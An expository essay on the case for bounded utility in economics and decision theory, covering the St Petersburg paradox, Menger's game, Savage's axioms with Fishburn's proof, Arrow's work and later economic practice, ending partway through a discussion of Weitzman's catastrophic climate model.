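# The case for bounded utility in economics and decision theory, from Menger to Savage

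## What is bounded utility, and how did Menger argue for it?

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A utility function is bounded if its values never go above one fixed number or below another. There are two main arguments for bounded utility. The Viennese mathematician Karl Menger published one in 1934, using a coin-tossing game with very large prizes. The other starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, which imply that utility has both an upper and a lower limit. Menger's argument is easier to state and grew out of a puzzle that was by then two centuries old.

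### The St Petersburg game

Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on, up to 2^(n−1) ducats for a first head on toss n. That outcome has probability 1/2^n, so it adds 1/2^n × 2^(n−1) = 1/2 ducat to the expected prize. Since there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the expected prize is infinite, and an agent who valued gambles by their expected prize would give up any sum to play. Yet Paul has a three in four chance of winning at most two ducats. Nicolaus Bernoulli, the Basel mathematician who posed the first version of the problem in 1713 (with a die instead of a coin), thought that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats.

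The game owes its name to the St Petersburg academy, which published the best-known answer to it: Daniel Bernoulli's paper of 1738, in English *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Daniel, a cousin of Nicolaus, proposed that people weigh the utility of money and not its amount. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Suppose Paul owns nothing but his place in the game. The prize 2^(n−1) has utility (n−1) × ln 2, so his expected utility is

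ln 2 × (0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …) = ln 2,

because the series in the brackets adds up to 1. That is the utility of two ducats, so Paul should be indifferent between the game and two ducats for certain. The value rises with his wealth, but slowly. Bernoulli put it at about three ducats for a man who owns ten and about six for a man who owns a thousand.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had reached a similar idea ten years earlier, in a letter that Bernoulli quotes at length. Cramer first suggested treating every sum above 2^24 ducats (about 16.8 million) as worth no more than 2^24. The first twenty-four endings then contribute half a ducat each, all the later ones together contribute one ducat, and the game is worth 13 ducats. He admitted that a hundred million brings more satisfaction than ten million, so he also tried a utility equal to the square root of the prize, which makes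 the game worth about 2.9 ducats. Of these three solutions, only Cramer's cap bounds utility, because the logarithm and the square root grow without limit, though more and more slowly.

### What a bound commits an agent to

A utility function u is bounded above if, for some number M, u(x) is at most M for every outcome x. It is bounded below if, for some number m, u(x) is at least m for every x. It matters whether a bound exists, but its numerical value means nothing by itself, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Doubling all the utilities leaves an agent's preferences unchanged.

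An agent with bounded utility can always prefer more money to less, although Cramer's cap gives the impression that the agent must at some point stop caring about further gains. For example, the utility function u(x) = x/(x+1000), for sums of money x from zero upwards, always increases with x but never reaches 1. A gain of 1,000 has utility 0.5, a gain of 9,000 has 0.9, and a gain of 999,000 has 0.999.

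Because its utility is bounded, this agent turns down some small chances of winning, however large the prize. A sure 10 has utility 10/1010, or about 0.0099. A chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, has expected utility p × x/(x+1000), which is always less than p. So if p is below about 0.99%, the agent keeps the sure 10 whatever the prize. At a 1% chance, the agent gives up the 10 only if the prize exceeds 100,000, while at a 2% chance any prize above about 980 is enough. The same agent values the St Petersburg game at a little over 5. Since expected utility is a weighted average of utilities, no gamble, even one with infinitely many prizes, can have an expected utility above the bound.

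### Menger's game

Karl Menger was the son of the economist Carl Menger. His note to the English reprint, *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979), dates the essay to 1923, eleven years before it was published. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, the editor of the Viennese economic journal rejected it because it had too many formulas, and it was published only after Oskar Morgenstern became editor.

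The essay's best-known step shows that Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, which resolves the original St Petersburg paradox by making the game's expected utility finite, fails to do so when the prizes grow fast enough. Suppose an agent with wealth W and logarithmic utility wins W·exp(2^n) − W if the first head comes on toss n. The agent then owns W·exp(2^n), whose logarithm is ln W + 2^n, so the prize adds 2^n units of utility. Since its probability is 1/2^n, each prize contributes exactly 1 to the expected gain in utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … is infinite.

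The argument works for any utility function without an upper bound, not only the logarithm. If u is such a function, then for every n there is some prize x_n with utility of at least 2^n, because otherwise 2^n would be an upper bound. Suppose a gamble pays x_n if the first head comes on toss n. Each term of the sum is at least 1, so expected utility is again infinite. The prizes need not be money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the modern literature usually states them directly in units of utility. The proof takes for granted only that a theory of rational choice has to rank gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.

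The mathematics shows that an agent whose utility has no upper bound faces some possible gamble with infinite expected utility, but not that anything is wrong with such an agent. For that, Menger needed a judgement about people. He wrote that even in the modified game "no normal person would risk his total fortune or a substantial amount", and that in the original game a man would not stake a considerable part of his wealth "if he is sane" (both quoted in Ole Peters, *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011)). Paul Samuelson, otherwise an admirer, thought Menger could have used such phrases more sparingly.

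Two arguments support this judgement. First, an agent with infinite expected utility for Menger's game prefers it to any sure sum, and even prefers a one in a billion chance of playing it, since a billionth of infinity is still infinite. Scaling down the payoffs doesn't remove the problem, because, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes, even a tiny fraction of such a lottery would still beat any fixed payment. Second, the preference is odd by the agent's own standards. Every prize the game can pay is finite, so a player who has just won would give up the winnings, whatever they were, for another turn. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it absurd that someone who bets only to increase their fortune should prefer a wager to every one of its possible payoffs. One can still accept all this and keep unbounded utility. *Evaluating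 the Infinite* (2025) describes a divided field in which many decision theorists rule unbounded utilities irrational, while others devise new ways to rank the troublesome gambles.

Menger proposed more than a bound on utility. *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger* credits him with the view that most people underrate very small and very high probabilities and overrate those in between, and that a person's attitude to risk depends heavily on how far their wealth exceeds what they need to maintain their current standard of living. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, adds that Menger treated probabilities below some cut-off as zero.

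Underrating small probabilities does not resolve Menger's paradox unless the agent ignores sufficiently small ones entirely. Suppose an agent gives each chance p a reduced weight w(p) that is still above zero. If utility is unbounded, we can choose prizes x_n with utility of at least 1/w(1/2^n), so each term of the weighted sum is at least 1 and the sum is infinite. But if the agent ignores every chance below one in a million, only the first nineteen tosses matter, and the total is finite even if utility is unbounded. Menger's essay therefore contains a second way out of his paradox. An agent who maximises expected utility cannot use it, because such an agent multiplies each utility by its full probability, so bounding utility is the only way out within expected utility theory.

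This second solution, ignoring small probabilities, is older than utility itself. Nicolaus Bernoulli told his cousin that measuring the pleasure of money did not solve the problem, and wanted chances of 1/64 or less set to zero, which makes the original game worth two and a half ducats. The naturalist Buffon put the cut-off at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day. Neugebauer concluded from his own experiments that subjects neglected prizes with a probability of 1/64 or less. A cut-off may well describe how people behave, but it is hard to defend as advice, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, and some order always turns up. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, regards all the rival solutions as disguised attempts to supply the missing behavioural reason for a bound. That is hard to reconcile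 with the cut-off, which works just as well without a bound.

### The price of a ticket

For decades nobody seems to have disputed Menger's mathematics, until Ole Peters of Imperial College London did so, first in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) and then at length in *Menger 1934 revisited*. Peters argues that Menger counted the utility a player gains from the prizes but left out the utility the player loses by paying for the ticket.

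With logarithmic utility, the omission is large. An agent with wealth W who pays a price P loses ln(W/(W−P)) units of utility at the moment of purchase. Paying half the fortune loses about 0.7 units, and paying 99% of it loses about 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the price nears the whole fortune. The problem therefore contains two infinities, one in the expected gain from the prizes and one in the loss from the price, and Menger considered only the first. To compare them, Peters stops the game after N tosses and refunds the ticket price if no head has come. The expected gain from the prizes is then N units, and a price of W × (1 − e^−N) cancels it exactly. However long the game, some price below the agent's whole fortune is too high. This contradicts Kenneth Arrow's 1951 summary of Menger's result, which said that an agent with logarithmic utility would pay any finite sum to play.

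Peters also points out a plain error in Menger's argument. The smallest prize in Menger's game is W·exp(2) − W, about 6.4 times the player's wealth W. Someone who pays their whole fortune for a ticket is certain to come out far ahead, so a normal person would have every reason to do it.

This objection undermines less of Menger's case than Peters claims, even if the question is still how much an agent would pay for a ticket. For any price short of the whole fortune, the loss of utility is finite, and the full game still offers an infinite expected gain. Peters suggests repairing Menger's slip by making the prizes exp(2^n), with no reference to wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility and a fortune of 1,000,000 would then pay 999,999 for a ticket, although the chance of ending up with less than 3,000 is seven in eight, so the repair hardly resolves the paradox. The objection also relies on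 the logarithm having no lower bound as wealth approaches zero, whereas Cramer's square root does have one. An agent whose utility is the square root of wealth W loses at most √W by paying everything, and would hand over the entire fortune for prizes of 4^n, whose square roots are 2^n.

Jayanth Varma, a finance professor at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, found a simpler reply, which takes the ticket out of the problem. Varma's blog post *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities* (2011) gives the idea in a few lines, and Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, works it out with the help of two equations from Samuelson. One can ask for the highest price f that a player would pay:

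U(W) = Σ 2^−n × U(W − f + X_n),

where X_n is the prize for a first head on toss n. Or one can ask what sure payment f* would make the player as well off as a free turn at the game:

U(W + f*) = Σ 2^−n × U(W + X_n).

In the second equation the player pays nothing, so their wealth doesn't approach zero and the infinite loss doesn't arise. The right-hand side is infinite in Menger's game, so no finite f* is large enough to satisfy the equation.

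Varma's reply to a separate argument by Peters is weaker. Peters defends using the logarithm of wealth because its expected change equals the rate at which wealth grows when a player reinvests it over many rounds. Varma objects that one random number between 0 and 1 can replace all the tosses, which leaves no time to average over. But Peters averages over repeated plays of the lottery, not over the tosses within one play, so replacing the tosses does not affect his argument. Peters's own admission that Menger's game would be a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity does count against it.

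The comparison with a sure payment needs no averaging and no infinite game. An agent with logarithmic utility and 100,000 dollars can choose either a trillion dollars for certain or a free turn at Menger's game. The trillion adds about 16.1 units of utility. The game adds one unit of expected utility for every toss it allows, so the agent prefers it even if it stops after seventeen tosses and pays nothing when no head has come up by then. This version pays only about 640,000 dollars half the time, and the chance that it pays less than a trillion is a little over fifteen in sixteen. The seventeenth prize, which makes the game the better choice, is a dollar amount about 57,000 digits long. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which repeats the charge that Menger in effect set the ticket price to zero, also calls the question of a bound practically irrelevant because financial wealth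 is always finite. But the seventeenth prize is finite too, and although no one will ever pay it out, the agent's preference for the game still follows from the utility function. Peters is right about what such an agent would pay for a ticket, but Menger's theorem still holds because it does not involve a ticket.

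## Why do Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded?

An agent who satisfied Savage's axioms and had unbounded utility would have to be indifferent between two particular acts and also prefer one of them. That is impossible, so the axioms imply that utility is bounded. Unlike Menger's argument, which assumes that nobody sane would stake nearly everything on his game, this one doesn't depend on a judgement about people.

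### The seven axioms

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. A state is a way the world may be, a consequence is an outcome for the agent, and an act is a function from states to consequences. In one of Savage's examples, a man has to finish an omelette for which his wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. He must decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be good or rotten. The act of adding it to the bowl gives a six-egg omelette in the state where the egg is good, and spoils the other five in the state where it is rotten.

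The agent has to rank every act, meaning every function from states to consequences, including acts that nobody could carry out. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, give the example of a traveller whose flight may not leave. Arriving by plane is a consequence, so there is an act that yields it in every state, even when the airline has cancelled the flight. The proof that utility is bounded relies on this very large set of acts.

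In plain words, the axioms are these:

- P1: The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: A preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which they have the same consequence.
- P3: If the agent prefers one consequence to another, the agent also prefers to get it on any event that has some chance of happening, other things being equal.
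- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: The agent prefers some consequence to some other.
- P6: If the agent prefers g to f, then for any consequence x there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unimportant that putting x in place of what f or g yields there leaves the preference as it was.
- P7, the dominance axiom: If the agent prefers f to every consequence that g could yield, f is at least as good as g. If the agent prefers every consequence that g could yield to f, g is at least as good as f. Both rules also apply within any single event.

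The first six axioms are enough to determine the agent's probabilities. One event is more probable than another if the agent would rather bet on it, and P4 ensures that the size of the prize makes no difference. With P6, we can split any event into two equally probable halves, then split those again, to measure the probability of every event as finely as we like. The same six axioms then give a utility function that ranks all simple acts (those with finitely many consequences) by expected utility.

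P6 also rules out any single consequence that is infinitely good or infinitely bad. Savage thought that not even death was infinitely bad for anyone who would accept the small risk of being killed while crossing the street to greet a friend. But P6 does not rule out an endless series of consequences whose utilities are finite but double at each step.

For acts with infinitely many consequences, the first six axioms allow strange preferences. In an example from Savage, the consequences are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and each has a utility equal to itself. The states are the positive integers. Each integer has probability zero, but the even numbers together have probability one half, which is possible because Savage requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events. The agent values an act at its expected utility plus a bonus, which is the probability that the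 consequence is arbitrarily close to 1. An act that yields 0 on odd numbers and 1 − 1/n on each even number n has an expected utility of 1/2 and a bonus of 1/2, so the agent prefers it to a sure 0.99, even though it yields 0 with probability one half.

This agent satisfies P1 to P6 but not P7. If we improve the act so that it yields 0.5 on odd numbers, its value rises from 1 to 1.25, so the agent prefers the improved act. But the original act, with a value of 1, is better than every consequence the improved act could yield, so by P7 it should be at least as good as the improved act. An agent who also satisfies P7 ranks all acts by expected utility, not only the simple ones.

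### From unbounded utility to a contradiction

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn gives the full proof in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970). Suppose an agent satisfies all seven axioms and the utility function u has no upper bound. Because events can be halved repeatedly, there are separate events B₁, B₂, B₃, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. For each n, choose a consequence x_n with utility of at least 2^n, and let f be the act that yields x_n on B_n.

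This is Menger's game in Savage's terms, and its expected utility is infinite. At this stage, expected utility ranks only simple acts, so the proof has to compare f with simple acts before it can use that fact.

Let x be any consequence. To show that f is better than x, cap f at one of its own prizes, x_N, so that the capped act yields x_N wherever f would have yielded something better. If the utility of each x_n is exactly 2^n, the capped act has an expected utility of

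(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + … + (1/2^N × 2^N) + (1/2^N × 2^N) = N + 1,

where the last term comes from all the events after B_N. The capped act is simple, so the agent prefers it to x as soon as N + 1 exceeds the utility of x. For a consequence with a utility of one million, a cap at the millionth prize is high enough. On the events after B_N, f yields something better than x_N in every state, so by P7 it is at least as good there as a sure x_N. On all the other events f and the capped act are identical. By P1 and P2, f is therefore at least as good as the capped act, and so it is better than x.

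Now let z be a consequence better than x₁, and let g be the act that yields z on B₁ and agrees with f everywhere else. By the same reasoning, g is better than every consequence.

Since f is better than every consequence, it is better than everything g could yield, so by P7 it is at least as good as g. Since g is also better than every consequence, it is at least as good as f by the same argument. The agent is therefore indifferent between them. But g yields something better than f on an event of probability 1/2 and the same as f otherwise, so by P1, P2 and P3 the agent prefers g to f. This contradicts the indifference, so u has an upper bound.

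The argument for the upper bound also gives a lower bound because, as Savage pointed out, his axioms still hold if we reverse all the agent's preferences, which turns u into −u. We can also prove the lower bound directly by using consequences with utilities of −2^n or less to build an act that is worse than every consequence, and then making one of its consequences worse still.

The contradiction comes from two ideas that both seem obvious. One is that an act is not better than f if f is better than everything the act could yield. The other is that an act is better than f if it never yields less than f and yields more half the time. They conflict only because the agent prefers f to each of its own consequences. That preference was merely odd in Menger's game, but it is inconsistent under Savage's axioms.

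### What Savage believed in 1954

Fishburn calls the proof essentially Savage's, though the theorem often goes under Fishburn's name alone. By Fishburn's account, Savage had the impression when he wrote his book that P1 to P7 did not imply a bound. Some years later, the two men discovered that this was false while working on a theory of gambles with given probabilities, which Fishburn first published in *Bounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1967). Savage recorded the discovery, "to my surprise", in a footnote added to the 1972 edition, and remarked that it puts his next several paragraphs in a new light. He added no note on the theorem to the historical survey of utility at the end of the same chapter.

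The paragraphs after the footnote explain that Savage had left a bound out of his axioms for convenience. He agreed with Cramer that the utility of cash must have an upper limit, and he thought there was a good argument for a lower one, because people accept a slight risk of losing everything they own every day to avoid more moderate losses. But statisticians often assume that the penalty for a wrong estimate is proportional to the square of the error, and if the unknown number can be of any size, so can the penalty. Savage did not think such penalties realistic for huge errors, but huge errors are usually so improbable that the simplification does no harm. A formal bound would have made every such example contradict the axioms, though the theorem means that these examples already did.

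Savage had also considered a simpler rule than P7, which was to rank all acts by expected utility and allow infinite values. He saw "no serious objection" to it, but an exercise that Fishburn later set, credited to correspondence with Savage, shows that the rule violates P2. Suppose acts f and g depend on a coin toss. On tails, both give a St Petersburg prize in units of utility. On heads, f gives 1 and g gives 2. Both acts have infinite expected utility, so the rule makes the agent indifferent between them. If we replace the St Petersburg prize in both acts with 0, their expected utilities become 1/2 and 1, and the agent prefers g. We changed only a prize that both acts share, and P2 does not allow such a change to affect the preference. The rule satisfies the other six axioms.

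### When the probabilities are given

Fishburn proves a parallel result for gambles whose probabilities are known from the start, as in a lottery, so the bound does not come from Savage's way of deriving probabilities from preferences. Suppose every gamble G in some set has a real-valued utility U(G), and the utility of a mixture of two gambles is the weighted average of their utilities. The standard axioms for this setting, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, ensure both conditions. Suppose also that a gamble certain to yield something better than y is at least as good as y.

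If u has no upper bound, let G be the gamble that pays x_n with probability 1/2^n, where x_n again has a utility of at least 2^n. Separate the first n prizes from the rest, and call the gamble on the remaining prizes R_n. Each of the first n prizes contributes at least 1, so

U(G) ≥ n + U(R_n)/2^n.

Once n is large enough, all the remaining prizes are better than some fixed consequence y, so U(R_n) is at least u(y). Therefore U(G) is at least n + u(y)/2^n for every large n, which is impossible if U(G) is a real number.

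G is a mixture of infinitely many consequences, and the result holds only for sets of gambles that contain such countable mixtures. If a set contains only gambles with finitely many prizes, utility can be unbounded without contradiction. The result also depends on the dominance condition. Fishburn describes a ranking that lacks it, in which the prizes are 1, 2, 3 and so on, each prize's utility equals its number, and the utility of a mixture of any two gambles is the weighted average of their utilities. In such a ranking, a gamble like G can have a utility of zero, which makes it worse than the smallest prize it could pay.

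### Ways to keep unbounded utility

An agent with unbounded utility must give up at least one of Savage's requirements, but can choose which. An agent who ranks acts by expected utility, allowing infinite values, violates P2. Few would want that, because the agent then ignores a sizeable improvement on heads whenever there is a St Petersburg prize on tails.

If we drop P7, the proof fails at its first step, which requires f to be at least as good as its capped version. Gaifman and Liu would accept this. They think a decision theory should handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences, and for simple acts P1 to P6 already give all the utilities needed. Savage had foreseen the objection. He granted that rounding the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond would make the number of possible lifetimes finite. But he replied that infinite sets often make a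 problem simpler. Geometry, for example, would be far harder if space had only an enormous finite number of points.

That is a good reason to use infinite acts, but it weakens the theorem as an argument for a bound. If infinite acts are only a convenient substitute for large finite ones, a contradiction that appears only in the infinite case may result from the substitution. If an agent with unbounded utility faces only simple acts, its preferences may be strange, but they are not inconsistent. It may, for example, prefer the seventeen-toss version of Menger's game to a trillion dollars.

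A less drastic domain restriction can keep many gambles with infinitely many prizes. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) uses such a restriction for the case where probabilities are given. The set of gambles must contain all finite mixtures of its members but need not contain all countable ones. Fishburn's axioms hold exactly when some utility function gives every gamble in the set a finite expected utility and ranks the gambles by it. The utility function may be unbounded.

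Wakker (1993) proved the corresponding result for Savage's theory much later, in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*. The result relies on a condition called truncation-continuity. If the agent prefers an act f to some simple act, there must be a consequence high enough that the agent still prefers f to the simple act after we cap f there. A matching condition covers acts worse than some simple act, with a floor in place of the cap. Wakker also requires every act in the domain to be as good as some simple act. This excludes the troublesome act in the proof, which is better than every consequence, because a simple act is never better than its own best consequence. But it allows normally distributed utilities, and the statisticians' squared errors as long as the expected penalty is finite.

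Wakker says that the theorem relaxes only one of Savage's postulates, completeness over all acts. That fairly describes what the agent gives up, but Wakker also has to replace P7 with a somewhat stronger condition to make up for the missing acts.

Wakker thinks it more promising to compare acts with infinite expected utility by their expected difference in utility, as economists do in growth theory. In Fishburn's proof, g is better than f by half the difference in utility between z and x₁, so g ranks above f by this method, in line with P2. The method violates P7, however, because f is still better than every outcome g could yield. It also can't rank every pair of acts. If two St Petersburg games use separate coins, swapping one for the other has an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, so the expected difference is undefined.

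### Is the fault in the utility function or in the axioms?

One can read the theorem as a proof that a rational agent's utility is bounded. It helps this reading that Savage chose his axioms without a bound in mind and even believed that they did not imply one, so nobody can accuse him of building the conclusion into the premises. (Kenneth Arrow later derived a bound from a similar set of axioms.)

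One can also take the bound as a sign that the axioms are too strong. Wakker does so, and blames the requirement that the agent rank every act, which he considers the most questionable condition in decision theory. Some acts may have no place in the agent's ranking, just as some functions have no integral. Mathematicians define the integral for simple functions, extend it by taking limits, and accept that some functions are left out, without concluding that there must be a largest number.

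A domain restriction of this kind can't just exclude acts with infinite expected utility, because Savage's theory derives probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, so we don't yet have them when we decide which acts the agent has to rank. Wakker's conditions avoid this problem because they are stated only in terms of preferences.

It is harder to say what the agent should do about the excluded acts. An agent may assign a tiny probability to being offered the act f from Fishburn's proof, even though nobody has unlimited prizes to give away. As with Menger's game, even a one in a billion chance of f is better than every consequence, so the restriction has to exclude any act that offers such a chance. If every option the agent has carries some chance of f, the restricted theory ranks none of them.

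## How far have economists accepted the bound?

Most economic theorists accept the bound, though most economic models don't impose it. Kenneth Arrow did more than anyone to persuade the theorists. In a 1951 survey, he restated Menger's argument in a few lines and called it "contrary to intuition" that a player would pay any finite sum for a turn at such a game (quoted by Peters). Like Menger's, his argument still depended on a judgement about people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Risk-Bearing* (1965), a set of lectures reprinted in a 1971 collection of his essays, Arrow instead derived the bound from axioms.

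### Arrow's axioms and attitudes to risk

Like Savage, Arrow assumed that the agent ranks every act. He added an axiom called monotone continuity, under which a strict preference can't depend entirely on a tail of ever less likely events. Suppose each of the events E₁, E₂, E₃, … lies inside the one before, and no state belongs to all of them. If the agent prefers g to f, and we replace whatever g yields on E_n with a fixed consequence, the agent must still prefer the altered g to f once n is large enough. The same holds if we alter f instead.

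To see how this produces a bound, take the act f from Fishburn's proof, a version of Menger's game. Let g be the same act with a better first prize, so that the agent prefers g to f. Replace every prize in g after the nth with g's first prize. By monotone continuity, the agent still prefers this altered act to f if n is large. But the altered act has only finitely many consequences, and f is better than every consequence, so f must be better than the altered act. This contradiction shows that utility has an upper bound, and a similar argument gives a lower one.

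An agent with unbounded utility has a reason to reject monotone continuity, even though it looks like a harmless technical condition. Such an agent values f so highly because of its tail, and so will not agree that the tail can be cut off without loss.

Arrow also worked out what a bound implies about attitudes to risk. Economists measure these by relative risk aversion,

R(x) = −x·u″(x)/u′(x),

which is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility (the utility of a little more money) falls when wealth x rises by one per cent. If R is always 1, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, and enough doublings will pass any limit. If R is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last. So for utility to be bounded above, R can't stay at or below 1 as wealth grows. Halving wealth over and over gives the matching result for the poor: if utility is bounded below, R can't stay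 at or above 1 as wealth approaches zero.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is for relative risk aversion to rise with wealth, from below 1 to above 1. For example, the bounded function x/(x+1000) has relative risk aversion of 2x/(x+1000), which starts at 0, reaches 1 at a wealth of 1,000 and approaches 2 as wealth grows.

Arrow hypothesized that people's relative risk aversion rises with wealth, so that they put a smaller share of their wealth at risk as they get richer. The evidence for this is mixed. In 2008, for instance, Chiappori and Paiella concluded from panel data that relative risk aversion is constant. But no such study can refute the bound, because relative risk aversion could be constant at every observed level of wealth and change only at higher levels.

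### The dispute of the 1970s

T. M. Ryan objected in 1974 that the bound hindered practical work, because "many of the most convenient forms", such as the logarithm and the polynomials, are unbounded and so seemed inadmissible. The logarithm is convenient because an investor who maximises it puts the same share of wealth into a risky asset whether rich or poor, which simplifies many models.

In his reply, published the same year, Arrow acknowledged that the result "clearly meets with a good deal of resistance". *Economics meets statistics* (Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues, 2013) describes the exchange as being about a trade-off, in which a theory that allows more utility functions can rank fewer gambles.

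For concave functions (those whose marginal utility never rises), the terms of this trade are generous. A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangents, so for any wealth a,

u(x) ≤ u(a) + u′(a)(x − a).

If we average over the outcomes of a gamble X, we get

E[u(X)] ≤ u(a) + u′(a)(E[X] − a).

The right-hand side is finite whenever the expected wealth E[X] is finite. An agent with a concave utility function therefore never assigns infinite expected utility to a gamble with a finite expected prize, even if the function is unbounded above. A finite expected prize is sufficient but not necessary, since Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function gives the original St Petersburg game a finite value even though its expected prize is infinite.

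The tangent argument does not cover losses. If a gamble leaves the agent with a wealth of exp(−2^n) with probability 1/2^n, for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, expected wealth is finite but expected logarithmic utility is minus infinity. An agent with logarithmic utility also needs protection against ruin, such as a guarantee that wealth will stay above some positive floor.

Fishburn gave the trade-off a general form in his axioms of 1975 and added a note on unbounded utility in 1976. None of this contradicted Arrow, who had assumed that the agent must rank everything.

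In 1977 Lloyd Shapley argued instead that nobody could pay the prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later made the same objection, writing that anyone who offers the game "is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

If the bank in the original game holds only 2^50 ducats, more than a quadrillion, the expected prize is just 26 ducats. A limited bank also makes Menger's game less strange. Suppose the bank holds 100 trillion dollars, and an agent with logarithmic utility and 100,000 dollars is offered a free turn. The bank can pay the first four prizes in full (the fourth is about 889 billion dollars) and pays everything it has if the first head comes later. The agent values this game at about 20 million dollars. Since the game pays nearly 300 million or more a quarter of the time, a sane person might well turn down 15 million for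 it.

Robert Aumann answered Shapley in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, pointing out that the prizes need not be money or goods. A lottery ticket might instead give access to religious, aesthetic or emotional experiences, which no bank has to pay for. Aumann's examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include entering a monastery and "engaging in research with possibly spectacular results". The tangent argument doesn't apply to such prizes either, because an experience isn't an amount of anything and so has no expected amount.

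Aumann's examples don't prove that such experiences can be good without limit, and a human life may be too short for that, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If an agent's utility is unbounded, then by definition there is no limit to how good outcomes can be for that agent, and the size of a bank doesn't affect how good they are. Shapley's argument explains why people would refuse to pay much for a ticket, but an agent with unbounded utility can use it only if certain that the largest prizes will never be paid.

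The most prominent economists of the time sided with Menger. In a 1977 survey, Paul Samuelson credited him with a "quantum jump in analysis" and thought the 1934 essay stood above all criticism. Harry Markowitz had conceded in 1976 that "we would have to assume that U was bounded" to avoid such paradoxes. His paper defended a rule for long-run investors that amounts to maximising the logarithm of wealth, which is unbounded in both directions.

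### Is a bound standard in economics?

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, calls bounded utility a standard requirement and cites Arrow. Some theoretical work does require it. But Ikefuji and colleagues start from the observation that economists modelling decisions under risk typically choose constant relative risk aversion. No utility function with that property is bounded both above and below if it is defined for all positive amounts of wealth.

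The table gives the usual functions of wealth x, with a condition that is enough to keep expected utility finite in each case.

| Utility function | Relative risk aversion | As wealth grows | As wealth nears zero | Expected utility is finite if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: ln x | 1 | Unbounded | Unbounded | Expected wealth is finite, and wealth stays above a positive floor |
| Power, α below 1: x^(1−α)/(1−α), e.g. 2√x | α | Unbounded | Bounded | Expected wealth is finite |
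| Power, α above 1: x^(1−α)/(1−α), e.g. −1/x | α | Bounded | Unbounded | Wealth stays above a positive floor |
| Exponential: −e^(−ax), a above 0 | ax | Bounded | Bounded | Always, if wealth can't be negative |

Only the exponential function is bounded both above and below, but its relative risk aversion grows in proportion to wealth. An agent whose relative risk aversion is 2 at 100,000 dollars has a relative risk aversion of 200 at ten million. If debts can be of any size, even the exponential function is unbounded below. So is every increasing concave function defined for all positive and negative amounts, because it lies below a sloping straight line.

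*A Note on the Representation of Bounded Utility Functions* (online 2009) reports that most economists choose power or exponential utility functions, and raises Arrow's objection to the power functions. Economists kept using them anyway. The graduate textbook *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, recommends bounding utility because of Menger's paradox, but a footnote adds that most functions in common use are unbounded and that modellers avoid paradoxes by considering only a limited class of distributions. In 2025, Moshe Levy argued that relative risk aversion must be close to 1, the value for logarithmic utility, which is unbounded.

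The theoretical support for a bound is also narrower than some accounts suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among those that entail a bound, but its argument shows only that no single outcome can be infinitely good. Fishburn's proof of a bound for given probabilities requires gambles with infinitely many prizes in addition to the axioms.

Economists have in effect adopted domain restrictions, usually without saying so. A model in which wealth follows a well-behaved distribution never produces Menger's game, so economists who use it don't have to decide whether utility is bounded. This causes problems only when they study a risk whose worst outcomes have no obvious limit.

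### Catastrophic climate change

Weitzman (2009) studied such a risk in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asked how much consumption society should give up today to provide one extra unit, for certain, in about two centuries. With the power function −1/x, which has a relative risk aversion of 2, the answer depends heavily on how poor our descendants might be. If they have a tenth of our consumption, an extra unit is worth a hundred times as much to them as to us. If they have a hundredth, it is worth ten thousand times as much.

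Suppose the growth of consumption (the logarithm of the ratio of future to present consumption) follows a normal distribution. If we know the distribution's spread, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite, because as collapses in consumption get more severe, their probability falls faster than the value of the unit rises. But we have to estimate the spread from finite data. Under Weitzman's assumptions about our prior beliefs, this uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose extremes are more probable. The value of the unit then rises faster than the probability falls, so its expected value is infinite, and the model implies that society should give up everything it has for a little more consumption in the future.

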